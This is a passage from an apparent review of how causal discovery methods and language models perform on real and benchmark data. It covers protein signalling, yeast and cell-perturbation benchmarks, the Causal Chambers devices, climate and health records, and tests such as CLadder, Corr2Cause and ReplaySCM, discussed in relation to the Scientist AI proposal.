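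If doctors followed earlier guidelines for other diseases, one mechanism for how doctors respond to guidelines could still cover the new case. Similarly, a model that includes each state's food stamp rules could use one mechanism for all the states, whereas in a predictor without the rules, the relation between income and food stamps would change from state to state. The 16 tasks tested the choice of features, not models with latent causes such as these, so they are weaker evidence against the Scientist AI design than against the advice to discard every feature that isn't a cause.

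Bengio and colleagues want future predictions to depend on mechanisms that past data have constrained. But they define a mechanism only as a function from true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output, without specifying which statements supply the inputs. "The bank fails" and "the lamp is lit" could share the mechanism of copying a single parent, so years of data about lamps would satisfy the requirement without revealing anything about what makes banks fail. In principle, given enough intermediate statements, one past coin toss and one past NAND gate, whose output is false only when both inputs are true, are enough to match any finite set of future probabilities as closely as one likes. To make past data constrain future predictions, Bengio and colleagues would also need a rule about which parents a shared mechanism may take, for example that events of the same kind must have causes of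 the same kind.

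## How causal discovery has performed on real scientific data

Researchers seldom know the true causal graph behind real data, so they have to score methods indirectly. In a simulation, they know the graph and can count a method's mistakes.

Many studies compare a method's graph with one that experts drew. This measures agreement with current knowledge, which may be incomplete, so a true arrow that the experts didn't know about counts as an error. The experts' knowledge may also come from a different setting. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling*, for example, reports that signalling networks in cells depend on the biological background, so a graph that is right for one type of cell may be wrong for another.

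Other studies hide the results of some experiments and check whether the method's graph predicts them. This doesn't require a reference graph, but an experiment on A shows only whether A affects C, not whether it does so directly. If the true graph is A → B → C, a method that wrongly adds the arrow A → C scores just as well. A correct arrow can also look false if its effect is too weak to detect.

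A few researchers have built devices whose causal relationships they know because they designed them. This makes the reference graph much more reliable, but the devices are simple, so a method that works on them may fail on data from cells or the climate. The Tübingen pairs avoid most of these problems because a method only has to find the direction of a single arrow.

### Proteins in immune cells

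The most widely used causal discovery benchmark with real data comes from Sachs et al. (2005), *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*. They measured 11 proteins and lipids in thousands of human immune cells, after treating some cells with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular molecules. Their algorithm inferred 17 causal links, most of which biologists already knew. It also predicted that the protein Erk affects the protein Akt. When the researchers suppressed Erk in new cells, the amount of active Akt fell.

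Later papers often give their methods only the 853 cells measured without these interventions, as Deleu and colleagues did in their first test. They then measure a graph's distance from the reference graph by counting the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get from one to the other. Graphs with few arrows do well by this measure, since an empty graph has a distance of only 17, as *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. In *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026), four methods, each with and without an added procedure, had distances between 12 and 18. The best one found about five of the 17 arrows and drew no wrong ones.

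Researchers don't agree on the reference graph either. The 17-arrow version appears to be the graph that Sachs et al.'s own algorithm inferred. If so, a method that scores well on it has partly reproduced the output of another algorithm, which also had the interventional data. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) adds three arrows that biologists expected and the algorithm missed, and reverses another. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) removes an arrow to avoid a loop, although real signalling may contain loops. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lists further doubts, including whether the chemicals acted only on their intended targets and whether unmeasured molecules affect several of the measured ones.

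*Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) reports distances of 18, 19, 21 and 22 between four methods' graphs and a reference graph with 20 arrows. Two of the methods did worse than an empty graph, which would have a distance of 20. Given the doubts about the reference, a difference of one or two arrows is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Deleted genes in yeast

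Yeast offers a better test, because biologists can delete one gene at a time and measure how the activity of all the others changes. In 2010, Marloes Maathuis and co-authors tried to predict such changes from 63 measurements of ordinary yeast, each covering 5,361 genes. They checked the predictions against 234 strains that each lacked one gene.

The IDA method uses the PC algorithm to find a set of Markov equivalent graphs. In each graph, it estimates one gene's effect on another by adjusting for the first gene's direct causes. This gives a list of possible effects for each gene pair, and IDA ranks pairs by the smallest effect on the list, which is a cautious lower bound.

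There were about 1.25 million possible effects, and the researchers counted the largest 10% in the deletion data as real. IDA's top predictions included more of these effects than those of two standard regression methods or random guessing. This is good evidence that a causal method can extract information from passive data that regression misses. However, IDA assumes that the data include every common cause and that all effects are linear, and neither assumption is likely to hold in yeast. The top predictions in a ranking can still be useful when the underlying graph contains many errors.

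Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen later applied invariant causal prediction to a larger dataset of 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 deletion strains. The method identified only eight effects, and held-out deletions confirmed six of them. As in the tests of prediction under distribution shift, the method was so conservative that it left nearly all possible effects undecided.

### The DREAM5 challenge

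In DREAM5, a competition that Daniel Marbach and co-authors described in 2012, teams had to work out which genes regulate which. The data included 805 measurements of gene activity in the bacterium *E. coli* and 536 in yeast. The organizers compared more than 30 methods against known regulatory links.

The best single method, GENIE3, does not use causal theory. It uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each gene's activity from the activity of its possible regulators. It then ranks the regulators by how much each one improves the prediction. Methods that searched for a causal graph did worse than average. Combining all the teams' rankings gave the most reliable results overall.

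In yeast, nearly every method performed close to chance. One likely reason is that the experiments measured the wrong variables. They measured how much messenger RNA each gene produces, but regulators act as proteins, and cells can switch proteins on and off without changing the amount of RNA. When they do, the true cause is a latent variable that more RNA measurements would not reveal.

### Interventions on hundreds of genes

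Experimenters can now reduce the activity of a chosen gene in each of thousands of cells and measure each cell's RNA separately. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two such datasets to test whether interventions improve causal discovery, as the theory predicts. One has 162,751 cells from the leukaemia cell line K562, with interventions on 622 genes. The other has 162,733 cells from a retinal line, with interventions on 383 genes.

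The researchers held out 20% of the cells and used them to calculate two scores. For the first, they took each predicted arrow from A to B, used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of B shifts when A is suppressed, and averaged the results. A higher score means the method found stronger effects. The second score, the false omission rate, is the percentage of pairs left unconnected in the method's graph that do have an effect, so lower is better. The researchers also compared the graphs with databases of known interactions.

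The original tests found no advantage for methods that used the interventions. GIES, which uses them, did no better than GES, its counterpart for passive data. GlaxoSmithKline's AI group, which had helped to build the benchmark, then held a competition to encourage better use of the interventions. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, report results that include the best entries. These are some of the scores for K562:

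| Method | Uses interventions | Average shift | False omission rate | F1 against databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 pairs | Yes | 0.590 | 0.169 | 0.039 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 pairs | Yes | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.223 |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.023 |
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.013 |
| PC | No | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.022 |
| Sortnregress | No | 0.161 | 0.171 | 0.084 |
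| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.175 |

Sortnregress, the deliberately simple method that sorts variables by variance, did better than PC, GES and GIES on all three scores. GRNBoost, a relative of GENIE3, had the lowest false omission rate because it predicted a large number of links, many of them weak or wrong.

Mean Difference, a competition entry, compares each gene's average activity in cells where another gene was suppressed with its average in untreated cells, and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. It has the highest average shift in the table, but that score measures almost exactly what Mean Difference estimates. The held-out cells received the same interventions as the training cells, so a high score mostly requires that the differences measured in one set of cells repeat in the other. The method does not distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

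A harder test uses interventions on genes that the method has never seen suppressed. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *PSGRN* on their winning entry, which labels strongly correlated gene pairs as probable links and then trains a classifier to refine those labels. On the unseen interventions, the entry's average shift was more than twice GRNBoost's. Mean Difference can't make predictions in this setting.

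Interventional data helped PSGRN. On K562, the average shift for its top 1,000 pairs rose from 0.22 with no interventional data to 0.46 with all of it. But much of its success comes from correlation. In a summary score over different amounts of interventional data, PSGRN scored 0.32, and choosing the 1,000 most correlated pairs scored 0.29. GRNBoost scored 0.12, and two versions of DCDI, a neural method based on causal theory, scored 0.10.

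### Why success in simulations did not carry over

The poor results of causal methods on cells could come from too little data, false assumptions or the wrong variables. Chevalley and colleagues found that, with passive data, having four times as many cells made little difference to most methods, so a shortage of cells can't be the main problem there.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested methods on simulated cells, changing one condition at a time. It scored them with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding wrong arrows. With ten genes and no measurement noise, the pretrained network AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80 and GRNBoost2 0.53. The causal methods therefore had an advantage under favorable conditions.

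- **Sample size:** AVICI and DCDI became competitive only with about 2,800 cells for ten genes and 4,400 for 40 genes. More cells barely helped GIES or Mean Difference.
- **Network size:** GIES fell from 0.76 with ten genes to 0.30 with 40, in networks where a few genes regulate many others. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours with more than 50 genes.
- **Measurement noise:** Real measurements miss many RNA molecules, so they contain many false zeros. When Sprengel and Velten simulated this, AVICI and DCDI lost much of their accuracy, and Mean Difference did best in the 40-gene networks.

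On real melanoma cells, the methods mostly disagreed with each other. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 genes, any two methods' graphs shared at most 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either. The data averaged 160 cells per suppressed gene, or roughly 6,400 cells for a set of 40 genes, which would have been enough in the noise-free simulations. Noise and false assumptions are therefore more likely explanations for the disagreement than sample size alone.

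One doubtful assumption is that the graph has no loops, because genes often regulate each other in circles. Chevalley and colleagues suspect that the competition entries did better partly because they allow loops and depend less on every common cause being measured. Their benchmark also drops most of the genes in the original data, so many common causes must be missing. Collecting data from more cells would not fix either problem.

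### Predicting experiments without a graph

A system could learn to predict the result of an intervention without first inferring a causal graph. Several groups have trained large neural networks on RNA data from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn enough about how genes work to make such predictions.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such models and two other neural networks with much simpler methods. In one test, the models were given the results of activating each of 100 genes alone and 62 pairs of them together, then predicted the results for another 62 pairs. One of the simple methods adds the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating A doubles the output of a third gene and activating B triples it, this method predicts that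 activating both will multiply it by six. The method had a lower error than all seven models, even though it used no data about pairs.

Adding the separate effects of two genes can't predict interactions, which are cases where activating both genes does something that their separate effects don't suggest. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities. No model was better at finding them than assuming that activating the two genes changes nothing.

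In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of suppressing genes whose suppression was not in their training data. None consistently beat a linear model or the average result of the training experiments. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on similar experiments in another cell line. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. The causal hierarchy theorem would lead one to expect this, and the result suggests that a Scientist AI could learn more from a modest archive of experiments than from a vast archive of passive observations.

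Several researchers replied that the scores were at fault. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures reward models for predicting an uninformative average. Suppose suppressing any gene triggers the same stress response in cells, and this shared response has four times the variance across genes of the response specific to each experiment. If a model always predicts the shared response, its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with every result, although it can't tell one experiment from another. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

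Better measures have produced more mixed results. *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models* tested nine models on 17 datasets with 24 measures and found that large pretrained models often beat simpler ones, although their predictions tended towards the population average. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) got the best overall results from a random forest that used an existing catalogue of what each gene does, so prior knowledge mattered more than a complicated network.

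Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing which genes respond. Many models predict one average cell per experiment, and the evaluation software copies that cell to match the number of real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. When the researchers increased the number of genes counted in one of the scores, the winning method changed in up to 87% of comparisons.

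Predicting specific effects remains hard. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), predictions from GEARS, a well-known network for this task, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual changes. Averaging the results of similar-looking training experiments raised the correlation to 0.21, and choosing the similar experiments perfectly would raise it to 0.59. The training data therefore contain useful information that GEARS does not capture.

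Two papers tested whether predicted experiments can replace or supplement real ones as input to causal discovery. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four causal discovery algorithms on the predictions of four models. The three older models did no better than a sparse linear regression on untreated cells. The newest, STATE, did better, with an F1 of 0.462, but missed more than half of the true links. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding predicted experiments to real ones reduced the share of effects that the CausalBench competition methods missed.

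### Devices with known causes

For *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two devices to test causal discovery methods with reliable reference graphs and plentiful data. One is the light tunnel on which methods for recovering latent causes later did very badly. The other is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. A computer can change most of the settings, and the researchers checked the reference graphs with randomized experiments.

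In the light tunnel, GES and UT-IGSP, a method for interventions with unknown targets, both found the main lamp's strong, roughly linear effects on the light sensors. They had trouble with the polarizing filters, whose nonlinear effect violates an assumption of linearity, and with small extra lamps that matter only when the main light is dim. The difficulty with the small lamps is that their effects are weak, and more data or better-chosen settings might solve it.

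The wind tunnel results are harder to explain. PCMCI+, a method for data recorded over time, missed most of the effects and did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data.

The researchers also used the devices to test whether causal predictors stay accurate under distribution shift. A formula that predicted a light sensor's reading only from its direct causes, the lamp's three colours, was the most stable when the researchers changed other parts of the tunnel. Formulas with more variables were more accurate at first but got worse when the changes affected those variables. This agrees with the theory, in a system where the researchers knew and had measured all the direct causes.

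Newer methods can do well on real data. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested whether methods could trace a disturbance in the light tunnel to its source. When the source was among the recorded variables, the paper's method scored 88% and the best competitor 100%. When the source was hidden and the methods had to name the variables it directly affected, the paper's method scored 87% and the best competitor 73%.

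### Climate and health records

Nobody can run controlled experiments on the Earth's climate, so climate scientists mostly check causal discovery against known physics. In 2019, Jakob Runge and co-authors applied PCMCI, the predecessor of PCMCI+, to 780 months of data from the tropical Pacific. Temperatures in the east, temperatures in the centre and air pressure in the west were all correlated with one another. PCMCI instead found a causal chain from east to centre to west, which fits the known circulation of air over the ocean. Recovering one known chain is a weak test because the researchers knew what a good answer would look like.

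In 2020, Peer Nowack and co-authors reported a more independent check. They used PCMCI to infer causal networks from air pressure data, both observed and simulated by many climate models. Models whose networks were closer to the observed one also reproduced rainfall patterns better, even though the networks were built without rainfall data. This suggests that the networks reflect real features of the climate, even if some of the arrows are wrong.

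In epidemiology, Anne Helby Petersen and co-authors (2023) compared the causal arrows found by an algorithm with those drawn by two experts, using records of a group of Danish men from birth in 1953 into their sixties. The algorithm was a version of PC that forbids later events from causing earlier ones. It recovered some of the experts' arrows, and did best on those the experts were most confident about. The experts later judged most of the algorithm's additional arrows plausible. This is encouraging, but it's much easier to find an arrow plausible after seeing it than to predict it.

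Causal discovery can produce a graph very close to an expert's if researchers supply enough background knowledge. In 2020, Xinpeng Shen and co-authors tested FCI and a greedy search on records of patients with Alzheimer's disease, and the best graphs nearly matched one drawn from the literature. The methods did best with repeated measurements over time and as much background knowledge as possible. Some of the agreement therefore came from the same medical knowledge that produced the reference graph.

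### Predictions that later experiments confirmed

A new experiment is the most convincing test, because nobody knew the answer when the algorithm made its prediction. The effect of Erk on Akt was tested this way. In DREAM5, the organizers combined the teams' predictions and tested 53 previously unknown regulatory links in *E. coli*. The experiments supported 23 of them (43%). In 2012, Daniel Stekhoven and co-authors used a more stable version of IDA to predict which genes affect when the plant *Arabidopsis* flowers. They then grew mutants that lacked the highest-ranked genes, and almost half of the mutants flowered at a significantly different time.

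These are real successes, since randomly chosen pairs of genes in *E. coli* would rarely turn out to be linked. But few of them are clear evidence for causal discovery. Most of the DREAM5 methods measured association, and biologists already knew which genes could act as regulators, so there was little doubt about the direction of each arrow. The *Arabidopsis* study used a causal method, but its success rate is impressive only if randomly chosen mutants would flower early or late much less often. The six effects in yeast were confirmed by experiments that biologists had already done, so they test the method's predictions but are not new discoveries. Laboratories are also more likely to publish predictions that succeed.

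### Systems that propose mechanisms and choose experiments

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly combined language models with explicit scientific models, as Murphy does in the Model Discovery Agent. Such systems can add latent variables as needed, which makes them closer to the Scientist AI proposal than algorithms that infer causal links among a fixed set of variables.

Besides the chemical reactions, Murphy's system modeled 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Each had 13 hidden variables, and the system received only glucose and insulin readings. After two initial recordings, it chose four more combinations of meals and insulin doses from a list of 48. It then predicted the results of 12 new combinations more accurately than two standard methods for fitting dynamic systems, and than a language model that predicted the readings directly. One of its models had extra latent variables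 that stored information about earlier insulin doses.

In a test with simulated nerve cells, Murphy gave several versions of the system the same experiments and candidate mechanisms but varied their assumptions about noise. Some versions allowed for randomness in the cell's ion channels, and others treated the cell as fully predictable. For one cell, allowing for randomness reduced the error from 7.41 to 0.38 without any additional experiments.

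Murphy scores the system on how well it predicts new experiments rather than on whether it found the true mechanism, since different latent mechanisms can predict the same results. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the system's explanations are right. The main tests all use simulators, so contaminated samples and broken instruments don't affect the measurements.

Some AI-generated hypotheses have passed laboratory tests. In a July 2026 *Nature* paper, Ali Ghareeb and co-authors described Robin, a group of language-model agents that looked for treatments for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested making cells at the back of the eye better at clearing away debris, and identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a candidate. Human researchers ran the experiments, and the drug had the predicted effect on cells. Nobody has yet shown that it helps patients with the disease.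 Robin doesn't search for an SCM, so its success is weaker evidence for causal discovery algorithms than for the division of labour that Bengio wants, in which AI proposes hypotheses and people run the experiments.

According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), evidence that AI systems can repeatedly go from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Mathematical programs can check thousands of candidate answers almost for free, whereas a biological experiment is slow and expensive and usually answers only part of a question.

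## Language models and causal knowledge from text

Much of what people know about causes is in writing, including the results of experiments that nobody will repeat. A Scientist AI would get most of its causal evidence from text, and today's language models give some idea of how much a neural network can learn that way. Researchers have tested them on four tasks that are easy to confuse:

| Task | Example |
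|---|---|
| Recalling a known causal fact | Does altitude affect temperature, or temperature altitude? |
| Computing an answer from a given graph | Given the invented hospital's graph and recovery rates, what share of patients would recover if everyone got treatment? |
| Inferring a graph from stated correlations | Severity and treatment are independent, each correlates with recovery, and no variables are missing. Does treatment directly cause recovery? |
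| Finding mechanisms from new data | From records of two switches and a lamp, work out that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is on. |

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Anyone who has read about mountains can answer the question about altitude without seeing any measurements, but no book contains the rule for this particular lamp.

### Recalling what people have written

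In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and co-authors gave language models the names of the variables in the Tübingen pairs, without the data, and asked which variable was the cause. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time. Additive noise methods, which get the data but not the names, had scored 63% to 69%. GPT-4 could draw on what people had written about pairs such as altitude and temperature, so the comparison doesn't show that it is better at analysing data. Kıcıman and co-authors also found that GPT-4 could reproduce much of the dataset from memory.

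In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for such successes. The same physics produces both weather-station measurements and an encyclopedia's statement that temperature falls with altitude. A model trained on the statement can repeat it without analysing any measurements. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the text already contains the causal assumption. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the answer and repeating it reduced the training error.

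Their own tests give this conjecture mixed support. They asked questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and 100% once the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 got them all right, although the questions may have been in its training data. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Those answers are unlikely to have been in its training data, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to the facts in the prompt.

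### Computing an answer from a given graph

Zhijing Jin and co-authors introduced the benchmark CLadder in 2023 to test reasoning separately from knowledge. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), CLadder has 10,000 questions across all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph and a question, computes the correct answer, and turns the problem into a short story, sometimes using nonsense words.

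Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the same program to generate 9,866 yes-or-no questions. They tested many language models and a random forest that received only superficial features, such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "increase". These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

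| | All questions | Average effect of a treatment | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0 | 98.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.0 |

On the original stories, GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about equally well with nonsense words (94.1%) and with causal relations that contradict common sense (95.2%). Recalling facts about the real world therefore can't explain its score.

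Clarke and colleagues think it has probably learned the patterns of CLadder's question generator instead. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer most questions about average effects. This shortcut would give the wrong answer in the invented hospital, so questions like that would make a better test. CLadder has been public since 2023, and four small models that had scored 52% to 64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 of its questions. When the researchers removed the graph and the background from the questions, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. Even when the questions lacked probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

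This is good evidence that a model can score high on CLadder without causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that current models don't reason. If comparing two numbers gives the right answer with or without the graph, deleting the graph doesn't test whether a model would use it when the answer depended on it. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest was at chance. A memorized shortcut should also work when the model answers directly, yet reasoning added 13 points.

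Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, another group's similar benchmark, which uses abstract variable names. Every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. They conclude that the GPT models' success on CLadder doesn't generalize. But these models differ greatly in ability, so when all of them score at chance, the questions may be flawed, for example because they rely on an unstated convention. Someone would have to check the questions by hand to find out.

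### Inferring a graph from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, created Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 questions. Each one lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables with names like A and B, says that there are no hidden variables, and proposes a causal relation. The relation is valid only if it holds in every Markov equivalent graph. Since most proposals are invalid, a program that always answers "invalid" is right 85% of the time, so the researchers use the F1 score, here out of 100:

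| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best of 17 models in 2023 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI, trained on the task | 94.7 |
| The same model, questions reworded | 55.5 |
| The same model, variables renamed | 67.9 |
| o3-mini (2025), one prompt | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, task split into four stages | 83.8 |

Rewording a question or renaming its variables doesn't change the correct answer, so the model trained on the task had learned more about the wording than about causes.

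Later researchers got better results by telling models how to solve the problem. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) led five models through the PC algorithm one question at a time, and all five improved. The o3-mini results come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), which splits the task into four stages: finding which variables are connected, identifying the colliders, orienting the remaining arrows where possible, and checking the proposed relation. Even the paper's single-prompt version describes the PC algorithm, so these scores measure how reliably a model can carry out a known procedure. Current models would probably do better than o3-mini, and an ordinary program can already carry out the procedure without mistakes.

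### Analysing new data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether a language model can do two things a working analyst must do: decide which causal question the data can answer, and calculate the answer. A program generates a new SCM, a dataset and a story, and the language model can write and run code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unrecorded soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. If an effect can't be identified from the story's graph, the correct response is to decline to estimate it.

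On an exam modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and the next ten models in the ranking passed 67% to 81%. The exam has only about 34 such tasks, which each model attempted three times, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. On numerical estimates, however, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.084, slightly higher than the 0.080 of the open-weight model GLM 5.3.

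*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) sets a task closer to what a Scientist AI's world model would have to do. Each of the benchmark's 1,300 items contains records of true-or-false variables under several interventions. The language model must write a formula for every variable that has causes. A program then runs these formulas under new interventions and compares the results with those of the true SCM. Formulas that differ from the true ones but give the same results get full credit.

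Suppose the true formula is C = A AND B, and A and B have the same value in every record given to the model. The formula C = A OR B then fits the records perfectly, but it predicts the wrong value of C when someone sets A to 1 and B to 0. Batzoglou chose the training interventions to rule out as many such alternatives as possible.

For each system, the table gives the percentage of items on which its formulas fit all the training records, then the percentage on which they also gave the right results under every new intervention. The last two rows are programs that search for formulas without a language model.

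| System | Causal order given | Causal order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61 / 34 | 63 / 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 / 29 | 42 / 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 / 26 | 18 / 12 |
| Graph search, then formula fitting | 100 / 60 | 100 / 62 |
| Direct search for formulas | 98 / 60 | 90 / 54 |

When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 found most of the arrows (F1 of 0.89 out of 1) but got every variable's parents right on only 28% of the items, since one wrong parent can fail an item. When the models also had to work out which variables had no causes, the best model succeeded on 5% of items, while the search programs succeeded on 53% and 56%.

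The search programs fit nearly all the training records but still failed on about 40% of items, mostly because other SCMs fit those records too. Batzoglou therefore made a version with extra records that ruled out every alternative the searches had found. In this version, a language model's formulas passed all the new interventions whenever they fit the training records, so the models' remaining difficulty was finding formulas that fit.

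The language models were much better at modifying an SCM than at finding one themselves. Given a valid SCM, they had to write a different one that fit the same records and name an intervention that would distinguish the two. With the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on 95% of items, although it had found a fitting SCM by itself on only 11% of the same problems. GPT-5.4 did this on 84% and had found a fitting SCM on 62%. The 2026 Scientist AI design could use this skill to propose rivals to a hypothesis and experiments to distinguish them.

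ReplaySCM's problems are small and have no noise or latent variables. The models had to answer in one attempt without tools, and a model that could write its own search program might match the programs in the table. Batzoglou's tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models.

### What text contains and what it leaves out

Text is a better source of causal evidence than passive records because it includes reports of experiments. But the experiments people describe are a biased sample, and the descriptions often leave out information a reader needs.

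Publication bias can reverse which hypothesis a result supports. Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if a drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. One published success then seems to raise the odds that the drug works by a factor of 16. But if 20 laboratories tried the drug and journals publish only successes, a single published success means the other 19 trials failed. The chance of that is 38% if the drug is useless and less than one in a trillion if it works, so the same article is overwhelming evidence against the drug. A Scientist AI would need a latent variable for the number of unpublished attempts, and text seldom provides direct evidence about it.

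People also exaggerate, and others copy the exaggeration. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and co-authors compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research they described. A third of the releases exaggerated causal claims, for example by presenting a correlation as an effect. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. A reader who treated the news stories as independent sources would count one press officer's mistake many times.

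Missing variables are harder to correct. If reports on the invented hospital and a thousand others like it leave out severity, combining them only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference. Other sources can help if they mention that doctors give this treatment mainly to severe cases, since the reader would then at least know that the comparison is unfair.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that recording who said what helps protect a system against someone who floods the internet with false claims. But attribution doesn't supply the results of unpublished trials or the values of unrecorded variables.

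Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a small system that treats statements as evidence about causes. It plays video games whose rules it doesn't know, and it may receive advice from an earlier player. It weights each theory T of the rules as follows:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

E is the system's own experience, and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would write that advice. For example, "avoid yellow at all cost" is more likely if the player believes yellow objects kill. In the researchers' tests with ten games, advice helped both people and the system learn faster and take fewer risks.

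The formula uses T for both the true rules and the adviser's beliefs, so it doesn't model sincere mistakes separately. This simplification is reasonable for games that the adviser has just played. In medicine or economics, a system would need separate latent variables for the truth and for the author's belief, as in the ulcer example.

### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Text can also teach a system how to find causes that no text mentions. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and co-authors trained neural networks to imitate records of an expert working with a small set of variables. The expert first changed the variables to see what each one affected, then used what it had learned to raise a chosen variable as high as possible. The networks never acted during training. In the test they could act, and they ran experiments to find a causal link that had never occurred in the records,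 then used it.

A language model trained only to predict text could apply similar strategies in a simple game if its prompt included a few examples with explanations. Explanations also helped in more complex environments, where they could even make it possible to tell apart two candidate causes that had always occurred together in training.

These results depend on having records that show someone experimenting, including what that person did and what happened next, and on the learner being able to intervene when it meets the new problem. Published articles are poor records of experimenting because they usually describe the experiments that worked, in a tidier order than the real one. Laboratory notebooks would be better training data. To intervene, a Scientist AI would depend on people to carry out its experiments.

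### Language models as a source of priors

Many researchers now combine language models with causal discovery. They use a language model to suggest likely causal arrows from the variables' names, and a statistical method to combine these suggestions with the data. Experiments can correct a bad suggestion, but if the only data are passive observations that fit both directions of an arrow equally well, the language model's suggestion determines the direction.

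It is hard to measure how much such suggestions help, because language models have memorized many of the standard test graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 could reproduce every arrow of three small, well-known graphs from the dataset's name and a list of variables. GPT-4 scored zero on the same test with four graphs from recent papers.

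They also compared methods on Asia, an old and widely used graph, and on a recent graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables. A method that used only a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Using the language model's graph as a prior for the PC algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. The lower scores on the Alzheimer's graph may partly reflect uncertainty in the reference graph, since five experts had disagreed considerably about it and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn.

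Other tests for memorization give mixed results. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that strong results on standard graphs may come from memory, so it builds new graphs from known causal relations. *DMCD* (2026) renamed the variables and rephrased their descriptions, and found no evidence that memorized graphs explain its results. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) reports an F1 gain of 0.062 over the better of the language model and the statistical method on a graph with 37 variables. Its gains were no larger on graphs that a language model recognized more easily, but the researchers say this check can't settle the question of memorization.

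A prior can reasonably include memorized facts, just as a doctor should use the knowledge that smoking causes cancer. But a score that depends on memorized graphs doesn't show how well the method would work on variables nobody has studied.

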